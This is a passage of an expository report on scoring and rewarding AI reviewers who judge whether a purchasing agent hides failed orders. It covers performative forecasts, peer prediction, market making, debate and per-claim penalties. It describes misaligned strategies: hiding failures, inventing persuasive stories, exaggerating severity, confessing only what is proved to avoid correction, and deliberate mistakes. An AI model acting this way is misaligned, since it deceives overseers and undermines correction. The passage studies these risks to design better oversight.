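*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters instead. An option that is easy to predict helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering the company towards it. But the company still has to observe the outcome of the option it chooses, and there is very little to observe after a shutdown.

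### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can change what happens even when the agent keeps running, but work on scoring rules generally assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956.

Suppose the company leaves the agent in use and asks for the probability that it will hide a failed order next month. The higher the stated probability *r*, the more closely the operators watch the agent. The true probability is 0.40 without a forecast, and the closer watching reduces it to 0.40(1 − *r*). A forecast of about 0.29 would be accurate, because it would lower the true probability to about 0.29. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*,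 call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

The Brier score rewards the counter-advocate for stating a slightly higher number, 0.33, which minimizes the expected squared error even though the true probability is then about 0.27. Exaggerating improves the score because the extra watching makes hidden orders rarer and therefore easier to predict. The gain is only 0.004, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards misstatement in some cases of this kind. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

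For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can keep the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an expert who stands to gain millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

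Closer watching can also increase the number of recorded faults, because operators catch failures they would have missed. A high forecast that prompts closer watching can therefore help make itself true. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. All three are honest by their standard, but a scoring rule favours either the highest or the lowest.

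Their remedy is to hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. The company could train the counter-advocate on finished reviews, whose recorded results don't change when the forecast does, then collect new outcomes and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process settles on a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcomes that follow from it, without rewarding the counter-advocate for choosing one fixed point over another.

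Other remedies change the scoring or the question. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* considers forecasts that depend on a stated condition. The counter-advocate could give one probability for ordinary watching and another for close watching. But if the operators use those numbers to decide how closely to watch, the company is again running a decision market.

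### Substitutes for the missing outcome

According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), randomised decisions, compensation and zero-sum scores are interchangeable ways of getting an outcome that the advice doesn't control. Another way is to score the forecast against something the company can observe whatever it decides. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) score forecasts against the decision maker's own private evidence. The experts forecast what that evidence will show, and the decision maker can then choose the best-looking option every time. In a simulation, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as an ideal reasoner with access to everyone's evidence.

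The company could keep a copy of every agent it reviews and later run the copy on recorded orders, including some that failed. It must test every copy, whatever the manager decided, so that the counter-advocate can't avoid the test by winning. Suppose the replay exposes 70% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A counter-advocate who believes there is a 40% chance that the agent is faulty should forecast a 31% chance that the replay will flag it, and a manager who knows the replay's error rates can convert this back to 40%. Because the replay is imperfect, the comparison with the suppliers' accounts raises the expected Brier score by only 0.007, compared with 0.016 when the company learns the truth.

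A replay can confirm that the model marks a failed order as complete when it sees these records, and the company can repeat the replay to find out how often this happens. But a replay may miss faults that would appear only with live suppliers and real payments. With the error rates above, a failed replay would raise a probability of 0.40 to about 0.90, but a clean one would reduce it only to 0.17. A clean replay would be even weaker evidence if the model could tell that it wasn't doing real work. The counter-advocate would also lose its reason to look for faults that the replay can't expose.

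Inspecting the stored model's internals could provide evidence against an innocent misunderstanding, if its internal activity differed between failed and completed orders while it marked both as complete. But this would not show how often the agent would have hidden failures in use, or how much damage would have followed. The company would also be scoring the counter-advocate against a test whose error rates are unknown for faults that nobody planted.

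A panel could also review the case months later, when suppliers have closed their books and unpaid invoices have come to light. It could then probably establish how many failed orders the agent had hidden before shutdown. This is often a better question to score than whether the agent would have done harm, because the evidence survives shutdown if the company keeps the logs. But a dangerous tendency that had never shown itself would leave no record, and the panel could only estimate what the agent would have done next.

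Panel members who know that the manager shut the agent down may assume there was a good reason. If they also read the counter-advocate's argument, the counter-advocate's reward will again depend on how persuasive that argument is. The company should give the panel the records but withhold the manager's decision and the counter-advocate's argument. Waiting months may be acceptable for a red team's bonus, but it would be too slow for training a model unless the company already had a collection of old cases.

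### Paying reviewers for agreement

If no test or later panel is available, the company can compare the counter-advocate's report with those of other informed reviewers, an approach called peer prediction. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because reviewers could always agree by calling every agent faulty. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a version that uses several similar tasks to penalise such agreement.

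Suppose two counter-advocates each compare the agent's reports with a different set of supplier accounts, and their errors are independent. They will agree on whether there is a mismatch in 79% of reviews. Findings on two different agents would agree 74.5% of the time by chance. If the company pays each counter-advocate the difference, honest work earns 0.045 on average. Calling every agent faulty earns nothing, because findings then agree as often across different agents as they do on the same one.

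In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They are rewarded for giving an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. If 30% of reviewers say the agent is faulty when the group predicted 10%, each of them earns ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, while those who say it is sound earn ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people with a particular view expect it to be more common than other people do, so the group tends to underestimate how common it is. Prelec designed the method for large groups, but a company might have only two or three reviewers.

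In a self-resolving market, reviewers give forecasts in turn. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a version in which the market may end at random after any forecast, and all but a few participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the final one. Later reviewers have seen the earlier forecasts and have their own evidence, so a late forecast can serve as a reasonable substitute for the truth.

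There is little practical evidence that prediction markets work when they are settled on their own prices. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The organisers settled it using the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the studies. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so this doesn't show how people would behave if they knew their payments depended only on other traders' opinions. The survey compares an ordinary market settled on its own prices to a bubble with no underlying value.

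Language models can at least be scored in a similar way. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) measures how much one participant's answer helps an expert predict another participant's answer. It finds that the method can evaluate models with only weak supervision and resists deception. But the method ranks models relative to one another, and a reliable ranking of reviewers would not show that a particular purchasing agent was faulty.

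All these methods can reward reviewers for sharing the same mistake. Suppose two counter-advocates come from the same base model and both treat terse reports as a sign of concealment. If half of all agents write tersely, whether or not they are faulty, the two will always agree when they review the same agent and will agree half the time when they review different ones. The scoring rule that penalises blind agreement would then give each of them 0.50, about eleven times what they would get for checking the suppliers' accounts. Adding more copies of the same model would produce more agreement without adding any evidence.

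Reviewer models would be less likely to make the same mistakes if they came from different developers and had access to different records. Seeded cases could reveal some of the shared mistakes that remain. The reviewers must also be unable to coordinate their answers, which is harder to guarantee if models tend to protect one another.

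## Paying for the change in the judge's belief

An accuracy reward gives the counter-advocate no reason to explain its probability to anyone. The company can supply one by scoring the manager's probability instead. The manager writes down a probability *p*₀ that the purchasing agent hides failed orders, hears the counter-advocate, and writes down a second probability *p*₁. Once the company has established the truth, with a replay or a later panel if it has shut the agent down, it pays

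*S*(*p*₁, *y*) − *S*(*p*₀, *y*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule and *y* is 1 for a faulty agent and 0 for a sound one.

The counter-advocate's reward is the change in the manager's Brier score, so it is zero if the manager's belief stays the same. Suppose the counter-advocate raises the manager's probability that the agent is faulty from 0.10 to 0.60. If the agent is faulty, the manager's score rises from 0.19 to 0.84 and the counter-advocate earns 0.65. If the agent is sound, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.64 and the counter-advocate loses 0.35.

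A counter-advocate whose own belief is *q* expects to earn

(*q* − *p*₀)² − (*q* − *p*₁)².

As with a plain accuracy reward, the counter-advocate does best by bringing the manager to *q*, the counter-advocate's real belief. If *q* is 0.40, bringing the manager to 0.40 earns 0.09 on average, and pushing them to 0.60 earns 0.05. Pushing them above 0.70 earns less than saying nothing.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

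The formula comes from the market scoring rule. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes it as a simple scoring rule when few people take part and an automated market when many do. Anyone may replace the current probability with their own. They receive the score of the new number and pay the score of the old one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) points out that nobody has a reason to refuse to take part, because leaving the number alone costs nothing and changing it to what they believe has a positive expected profit.

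The scores of the intermediate probabilities cancel out, so if three people move the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, then to 0.20 and then to 0.60, the company pays the same total as for a single move from 0.10 to 0.60. With a base rate of 0.10 and the Brier score, the company expects to pay at most 0.09 per review, even if the participants always discover the truth.

Hanson notes that the sponsor pays least, on average, by starting from its honest belief. A manager who carelessly wrote down 0.50 would pay the counter-advocate an average of 0.16 just for pointing out the base rate.

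Rewarding the change in the judge's belief gives the counter-advocate no more reason to search than a plain accuracy reward does. The comparison with the suppliers' accounts is still worth only 0.016, because the company subtracts the same starting score whether or not the counter-advocate searches.

Participants in Hanson's market enter the number themselves, but here the manager enters it, so a sound argument that the manager can't follow earns nothing. This may partly explain why Kenton and colleagues' critic learned so slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict.

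### A misleading argument for a true conclusion

The reward depends on the manager's final belief, not on how the counter-advocate changed it. Suppose a statistical analysis of payment dates has convinced the counter-advocate that the probability of a fault is 0.60. The manager can't follow the analysis, so it would raise their probability only to 0.30. An invented story about an unpaid supplier would raise it to 0.60. On average, the counter-advocate would earn 0.16 by presenting the analysis and 0.25 by telling the story.

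The manager's final number would fairly reflect the evidence, and the manager would correct the agent either way. But the engineers would retrain the agent against a failure that never happened. The manager would also learn to trust the kind of story a less scrupulous counter-advocate could tell about a sound agent.

Worse, nobody has a reason to expose the story. A second counter-advocate that also put the probability at 0.60 would expect to lose 0.09 by refuting the story, because the manager's probability would fall back to 0.30. It could avoid the loss only by finding an equally convincing honest argument.

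A cautious manager can encourage exaggeration too. Suppose the manager starts at 0.10 and moves only halfway towards the number the counter-advocate claims. A counter-advocate that believes 0.40 then does best by claiming 0.70, which brings the manager to 0.40. A manager who took the same claim at face value would end up at 0.70, so a model trained with sceptical judges could mislead trusting ones.

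### Paying for any movement at all

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a reward that is easy to confuse with this one. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will believe about a question at the end of the process. Another, the adversary, writes an argument meant to change that estimate as much as possible. The predictor reads the argument and estimates again, and they continue until the estimates settle. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final answer. Training scores the predictor against that answer, and pays the adversary

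|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|,

the distance that its argument moved the estimate. Afterwards the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

An adversary that moves the estimate from 0.10 to 0.60 earns 0.50 whether or not the purchasing agent is faulty. The company can therefore pay it without ever learning the truth, which is an advantage when shutdown hides it. But an adversary that believes 0.40 now earns more by pushing the estimate to 0.60 than by stopping at 0.40. The next turn provides a check on this, because the adversary can then earn another 0.20 by exposing the exaggeration and bringing the estimate back to 0.40. An adversary earns money here for refuting a bad argument for a true conclusion, whereas under a belief-change reward it would lose money.

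Hubinger compares the settled estimate to a market price that no trader can profit by changing. Developers should be able to learn from the estimate what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. He acknowledges this belief could be wrong if some false arguments remain more convincing than the true ones.

The adversary must also care only about its current turn. Suppose it has one finding that raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.40 and another that brings it back to 0.10. Presenting both at once earns nothing, but presenting them in separate turns earns 0.60. Hubinger traces a version of this problem to Katja Grace's idea of paying a liar for each piece of information that changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the idea would not work because the liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger thinks the single-turn requirement is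 an advantage, because checking whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans. A belief-change reward doesn't need the requirement to stop the adversary from gaining by moving the manager's estimate up and back down, since doing so earns zero in total.

To discourage lies, Hubinger would save a copy of the adversary with each argument. On the next turn, the adversary could question that copy or inspect its internals, and show the person that the earlier argument was a lie. If the predictor learned to account for this, lies would no longer change its estimate or earn a reward. This depends on tools that can reveal when a model is lying.

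#### The replies to Hubinger

One commenter objected that in market making the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments shown, while a judge in a debate only has to say which side is right about one disputed point. Suppose the question is the total of a thousand payments, and each argument can add only two numbers. In a debate, one side can claim a total for each half of the list, and the other can pick the half whose total is wrong. They then split that half the same way, and reach a single payment in about ten steps. Market making would need about a thousand arguments, because the person has no reason to trust a claimed total for half the list.

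Hubinger answered that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor is right about single payments, the adversary can use those answers to correct the predictor's totals for pairs of payments, then for groups of four, and so on. The commenter replied that people would then have to trust answers they couldn't check, and two wrong answers could support each other. A case about whether an agent intended to deceive also has no obvious smaller question to start from.

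The same commenter doubted that the estimates would settle on the truth, because an adversary earns nothing when the predictor is always right. In the commenter's example, the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads. The judge can look at one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. An adversary that always revealed every coin would earn nothing, since the predictor would give the final count immediately. An adversary that reveals a random coin each turn keeps earning reward, because each coin moves the estimate by about half a head. Hubinger replied that such an adversary would be taking into account how its habits had shaped the predictor, which he does not count as caring only about the current turn. The commenter was not convinced that training would produce an adversary without that tendency. They did not resolve the disagreement, and both said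 they would like to see experiments.

Estimates can also stop changing for bad reasons. Another commenter imagined a message telling the person to run out of the room, after which no argument could change their mind. Much the same would happen if a manager were persuaded to stop reading after the first page.

#### An experiment without the incentive

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with existing models. The same model played both roles. As market maker it gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and as trader it argued to change the market maker's belief as much as possible. The exchange ended when the market maker had given ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

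The researchers compared the first and final judgments on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points for the Qwen models. The GPT and Llama families gained between 0.7 and 5 points on four of the sets and lost about a point on questions of justice. Two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, did worse on four of the five.

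The researchers only prompted the models and did not train them, so the results show that being challenged often helps a model, but not what a model would learn from being trained on the reward. Some of the gain could also come from having more chances to reconsider. Gho and colleagues assumed that both sides acted in good faith, and they acknowledge that rewarding the trader for changing the judge's belief could lead to deceptive arguments. Their stopping rule would also be too loose for the purchasing case, where estimates drifting between 0.12 and 0.30 would count as settled even though the manager's threshold lies between those values.

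### Dividing the credit

A company that hires two red teams has to decide which team changed the manager's mind. Suppose both teams find the same hidden payment, and exposing it improves the manager's score by 0.25. One method pays each team what the company would have lost without that team. In this case neither team is paid, because the other team's report would have been enough.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages what each team adds over every possible reporting order. Each team adds 0.25 when it reports first and nothing when it reports second, so each earns 0.125. Hanson's rule uses the actual order and gives the full 0.25 to the team that reported first.

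The results change if each team holds half of a proof and neither half convinces the manager alone.

| | What would be lost without each team | Shapley value | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the same fault | 0 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.25 to the first, 0 to the second |
| Each holds half of a proof | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0 to the first, 0.25 to the second |

Paying nothing for a duplicate gives a team the right incentive before it starts, even though it looks unfair. Suppose each of two teams has an independent 40% chance of finding the fault. A second search helps only if the first team fails, so it is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06 to the company. A team paid only for what would be lost without it also expects to earn 0.06. Under the Shapley value it would expect 0.08, so it might carry out a search that cost 0.07, more than the company gains from it.

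But paying each team for what would be lost without its report also causes problems. Two teams that find the same fault can agree that only one will report it and then split the 0.25, so the company loses the second team's confirmation. And when each team holds half of a proof, the company pays each of them 0.25, or 0.50 in total, for an improvement of 0.25.

Rewards based on the Shapley value never add up to more than the total improvement, but a team can increase its share by pretending to be two. If three apparent teams report the same fault, each gets 0.083, so a team that controls two of them gets 0.167 instead of the 0.125 it would get as one of two teams. This would be especially easy with models, which anyone with access can copy. The calculation also requires knowing how far the manager would have moved after hearing each possible combination of reports. This can't be tested on a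 human manager, who can't forget an argument after hearing it, but a model acting as judge can start afresh for each combination. With ten counter-advocates, that would require 1,024 runs.

Conitzer treats paying several forecasters as a problem in mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to act as the designer wants, and considers several mechanisms built on proper scoring rules. In a review, the parties choose when to speak as well as what to report. Paying for reports in the order they arrive encourages a team to hurry when it expects others to find the same thing, and to wait when its evidence will earn more after someone else's. Sealed reports with a common deadline remove both incentives, but the company then needs another way to divide the credit.

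### When the AI admits the fault first

The AI under review can also change the manager's belief. If it admits to hiding failed orders and the manager believes it, the manager's probability rises from 0.10 to nearly 1. A counter-advocate that proves the same fault afterwards earns almost nothing, although it would have earned 0.81 by speaking first.

A false denial has the opposite effect. If the AI lowers the manager's probability to 0.02 before the counter-advocate proves the fault, the counter-advocate earns 0.96 for the proof. So it benefits when the AI lies, and it has a reason not to ask questions that might bring out an early confession. The company could instead reward it for the whole change from 0.10, whoever caused it. That would reward skilful questioning, but it would equally reward a counter-advocate that had done nothing to bring about a confession.

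The company could apply the same reward to the AI's own testimony. A faulty AI that speaks first would earn 0.81 for confessing and lose 0.15 for a denial that lowers the judge's probability of a fault to 0.02. If it speaks after the counter-advocate has proved the fault, it earns nothing for confessing. It has also seen the evidence by then, so an AI inclined to stay in use could admit only what has already been proved. Both are reasons to ask the AI first. Even then, the AI might care more about avoiding correction than about the reward for confessing.

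Hearing the AI first also makes its silence some evidence that it isn't faulty. If half of all faulty agents confess, only about 5% of agents that don't confess are faulty. The comparison with the suppliers' accounts is then worth 0.0056 to the counter-advocate instead of 0.016. Most of that fall is justified, because the comparison now saves the company only 0.03 per review instead of 0.15. But some agents may confess only because they expect a search. A belief-change reward gives the counter-advocate nothing for deterring concealment, so its reward is smaller when the threat of a search works well. If the counter-advocate stops searching as a result, those agents could go back to hiding their failures.

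### Training critics for improvement

Two training methods from 2026 reward improvement rather than a good final result. Both use questions with known answers, and neither involves a critic that has to persuade a judge.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained small models to solve mathematics problems in two rounds. Three generators each answer the problem, then three critics read their answers and give their own. If *a* is 1 when a critic's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *g* is the share of generators that were right, the critic's training signal is

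2(*a* − *g*) + a small adjustment for length.

When one generator in three is right, a critic gains 1.33 for a right answer and loses 0.67 for a wrong one, before the adjustment. When all three are right, a critic gains nothing for repeating their answer and loses 2 for giving a different one.

Average accuracy on five sets of problems was 41.9%, compared with 39.9% when the original model filled all six roles. Removing the subtraction of *g* lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095). One would expect a small effect, because the critic can't influence *g*, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward. In the same way, subtracting the manager's starting score doesn't change where the counter-advocate should try to move that score. In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, a subtraction like this affects how noisy the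 training is but not its average direction.

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on another result. Their critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested. But the rate was 18.5% for the original model and 19.3% for a model slightly less accurate than the original. The most accurate model had the lowest rate, 16.9%, probably because its generators left fewer mistakes to correct. The rate is therefore a weak measure of what the critics learned.

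*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, reads a comment that challenges the answer, supports it, or asks the model to check it, then answers again. The comments come from templates and contain no information about the question. The reward depends on both answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
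|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with four billion parameters and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with nine billion. In the larger model, rewarding only the final answer had almost no effect. The share of answers that the model corrected rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, but the share it made wrong also rose, from 2.68% to 3.72%. Rewarding the change between answers brought accuracy to 50.12%, with 7.54% of answers corrected and 3.33% made wrong. Adjusting the weights and concentrating the training on the second answer raised accuracy to 53.00%. The last 2.6 points came from a separate model that chose the final answer, so the reward does not account for the whole improvement.

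Rewarding repairs could give a model an incentive to make mistakes on purpose, since a repaired answer earns 0.4 more than one that was right from the start. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by focusing training on the second answer. First answers became slightly less accurate in the smaller model and slightly more accurate in the larger one, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to make deliberate mistakes. A counter-advocate would have a similar incentive if it could influence the manager before the manager wrote down the first probability.

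The ReCrit weights also favour keeping an answer. On a yes-or-no question, the model does best to change its answer only when it thinks the first one is at least 59% likely to be wrong. A company could choose weights to match its losses, for example by paying the counter-advocate 4 for turning a missed fault into a correction, charging it 1 for causing a needless correction, and paying nothing if the manager's decision stayed the same. This would give the counter-advocate the manager's threshold and the company's motive to search, as a full share in the company's results would. Unlike the Brier version, this reward would not encourage it to correct the manager's probability when the decision was already right.

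Rewarding a counter-advocate for changing the judge's belief requires a judge that changes its mind for good reasons. If the judge is a model, the company could train it with a method like ReCrit's. Training on templates that sometimes challenge right answers and sometimes support wrong ones teaches a model not to rely on the critic's tone. It can't teach the model to recognise a specific, well-written false accusation, because the templates don't contain any.

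## Paying for each confirmed fault and penalising false accusations

Verdict rewards and belief-change rewards both depend on the judge weighing the whole case sensibly. The company can rely less on the judge by splitting the counter-advocate's case into separate accusations and rewarding each one that an independent check confirms.

### How the payment works

The counter-advocate files each accusation as a separate claim and attaches the record that supports it. For example, it might claim that the purchasing agent marked an order for printer paper as complete after the supplier had rejected it. A checker, preferably not the manager who decides the case, tests the claim by contacting the supplier. The checker may test every claim or only a random sample. The company pays *R* for each claim the checker confirms, charges *F* for each one the checker refutes, and pays nothing if the records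 are inconclusive.

Suppose the checker is always right and the counter-advocate thinks a claim has probability *q* of being true. Filing it earns *qR* − (1 − *q*)*F* on average, so the counter-advocate gains by filing when

*q* > *F*/(*R* + *F*).

With *R* = 1, a penalty of 0.25 makes a claim worth filing if it is more than 20% likely to be true, while a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. The company can therefore control how speculative the claims are by setting the penalty.

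This reward works better after a shutdown than an accuracy reward does, because the logs and the supplier's accounts still record what happened to the printer paper. It also gives the manager reasons and the agent something specific to answer.

A true claim can still lead to a needless correction. If the company pays 1 for each confirmed mismatch between the agent's reports and the suppliers' accounts, the counter-advocate earns as much from innocent mismatches as it would under a verdict reward of 1.

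### Small faults and inflated severity

A flat reward per fault encourages the counter-advocate to collect whatever is easiest to find. Suppose it can show that the agent logged a delivery a day late, which happens with 30% of faulty agents and 25% of sound ones. That evidence raises the probability of a fault only from 0.10 to about 0.12, whereas a mismatch raises it to 0.40.

The company could weight each claim by how much it should change the manager's mind. For example, it could pay in proportion to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears with faulty agents divided by how often it appears with sound ones. A late entry then earns ln 1.2 = 0.18 and a mismatch earns ln 6 = 1.79. The weights of independent findings add up, and the manager should correct the agent once the total passes ln 2.25 = 0.81. Five late entries would pass that threshold, but one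 wrongly set clock could have caused all five. The company should therefore pay once for each cause, so that the counter-advocate can't gain by splitting one fault into many claims.

Usually nobody knows the likelihood ratios, so the company would have to use rough grades. Suppose it pays 5 for a serious fault and 1 for a minor one, and the counter-advocate proposes the grade. If the checker misses an inflated grade one time in five and otherwise lowers it, calling a minor fault serious earns 1.8 on average instead of 1. To make inflating the grade earn less than reporting it accurately, the company has to charge more than 1 for each lowered grade. The counter-advocate would then lose money for reporting a real but minor fault whenever the checker lowered its grade.

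Reports to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, suggest that claims of faults are normally inflated. In November 2026 its maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding security flaws in open-source software. Stenberg (2026), curl's founder, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Claims |
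|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last claim was backwards, and following its advice would have created the weakness it described. Still, 41 of the 45 claims identified something real. Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity grade.

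curl no longer pays for reports, so a bounty can't explain the inflation. Human reporters also find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, points out. But honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, and Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Some of that may be selection, since someone who thought a flaw harmless would have less reason to file a security report.

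The OSS-Scanner results also show how much the total reward depends on which claims count as refuted. If curl had paid 1 for each vulnerability and charged 1 for every other claim, the scanner would have lost 35. If curl had charged only for the four claims that described no real bug, the scanner would have gained 1. The harsher rule would discourage reports like the 36 that described genuine bugs but not vulnerabilities, while the milder rule would do nothing to stop the scanner from overstating the severity of such bugs.

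### When a penalty works

The counter-advocate may also have a stake in the verdict, through a bonus or its reputation. Let a win be worth 1, and leave the payments for confirmed claims aside for now. A false claim raises the chance of winning by *a*, and the checker catches it with probability *d*. Filing it loses money on average if

*a* − *dF* < 0, that is, if *F* > *a*/*d*.

A true claim raises the chance of winning by *b*, but the checker wrongly refutes it with probability *e*. Filing it still pays if

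*b* − *eF* > 0, that is, if *F* < *b*/*e*.

The penalty has to lie between *a*/*d* and *b*/*e*. The table compares two checkers when *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3.

| | Poor checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a false claim (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Wrongly refutes a true claim (*e*) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty must be above | 2 | 0.4 |
| Penalty must be below | 1.5 | 6 |

With the poor checker, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to stop false claims would also stop true ones. With the better checker, any penalty above 0.4 and below 6 works. A workable penalty exists only if *d*/*e* > *a*/*b*, and *F* does not appear in that condition. The quality of checking therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

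Checking fewer claims does less harm than checking them badly, so a company short of time should check a few properly instead of glancing at them all. If the better checker tests one claim in five, chosen at random, *d* and *e* both fall to a fifth and the limits become 2 and 30. The company then needs a larger penalty, but the limits leave a wide range to choose from.

When true claims persuade the manager more than false ones do, even a checker that guesses can help. If *d* and *e* are both 0.2, a penalty between 1 and 1.5 works because it discourages all claims, but only true ones are persuasive enough to be worth making anyway. If false claims are just as persuasive, the checker must refute them more often than true ones.

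A reward of 1 for every claim that passes the check changes both limits. If the checker confirms whatever it doesn't refute, the limits become 1.4 and 25 for the better checker. For the poor checker they become 11 and 5.5, so the reward makes the problem worse by rewarding false claims that get through.

### What happened to curl's bug bounty

Software projects have long paid for confirmed faults through bug bounties, which offer outsiders money for security flaws they find. The curl project began its main bounty programme in April 2019 and ended it in January 2026, as Stenberg recounts in *The pressure* and two earlier posts. The programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did.

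Language models had written many of the false reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) debunks one that described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. Some people also twisted whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at length without helping to fix anything. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

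The bounty can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne, the company that hosted the programme, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Reports to those projects stayed mostly flat or declined slightly, while reports to curl rose sharply.

The programme rewarded true reports but charged almost nothing for false ones. The average payment was about $1,150. If we ignore the effort of writing a report, someone with a 5% chance of being right would stop submitting if each rejection cost more than about $60, while someone with a 15% chance would stop at about $200. A $100 penalty might therefore have deterred the first person but not the second. But Stenberg decided against an entrance fee, because international payments are complicated and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings.

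curl tried penalties that didn't involve money. According to the Linux news site LWN, it required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them achieved little because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only to some degree. A company has more control over a counter-advocate. It can lower a model's reward during training, or hold back part of a red team's fee until the checks are complete.

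After curl stopped paying for reports, it received fewer. In his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg warned that it was too early to draw conclusions, since the project had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, and some false AI reports still arrived. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without resuming payments. Reports then rose to more than one a day, about double the 2025 rate, and their quality was much better than before. By October, invented reports had practically disappeared.

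The end of the bounty probably wasn't the main cause of this improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes it mainly to better tools, and maintainers of other projects had seen the same change. It is more informative that the reports returned without any payment. Once AI makes searching easy, people may search without a bounty, and the shortage is then in checking what they find.

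Checking reports was slow even before their number surged. Stenberg (2025) describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how, when curl received three or four reports a week in 2025, assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days and usually occupied several members of a team of seven. Better reports take even longer because the maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. In October 2026 the overload led curl to make reports of low and medium severity public so that outsiders could help. A company whose counter-advocate can keep producing claims indefinitely could limit the number per review. A weak claim would then take the place of a stronger one, which would discourage weak claims without a fine.

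### Checking one disputed step in full

A manager with little time for checking can catch more false claims by letting an opponent choose which ones to check. Suppose the counter-advocate files a hundred claims, one of them false, and the manager has time to check only one. If the manager picks at random, they will find the false claim 1% of the time. If the AI under review knows which claim is false and chooses the one to check, the manager will find it every time.

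Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turn this idea into a form of debate. One model writes out every step that leads to its answer, and its opponent picks one step to challenge as wrong. The judge checks that step in full and ignores the others, so its work barely grows with the length of the argument. If the step is wrong, the opponent wins; otherwise the first model wins. A wrong answer must rest on at least one wrong step, so an honest opponent always has one to challenge. If every step is right, the first model wins whichever one its opponent picks.

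This is called debate with cross-examination because each side and the judge can also question separate copies of a model. The copies cannot communicate with one another, which makes it harder to keep up a consistent lie. In practice, the questioner can remove the earlier messages and question the same model again. The models still train to win, so the reward is a verdict reward, but the verdict depends on a fact that the judge has checked.

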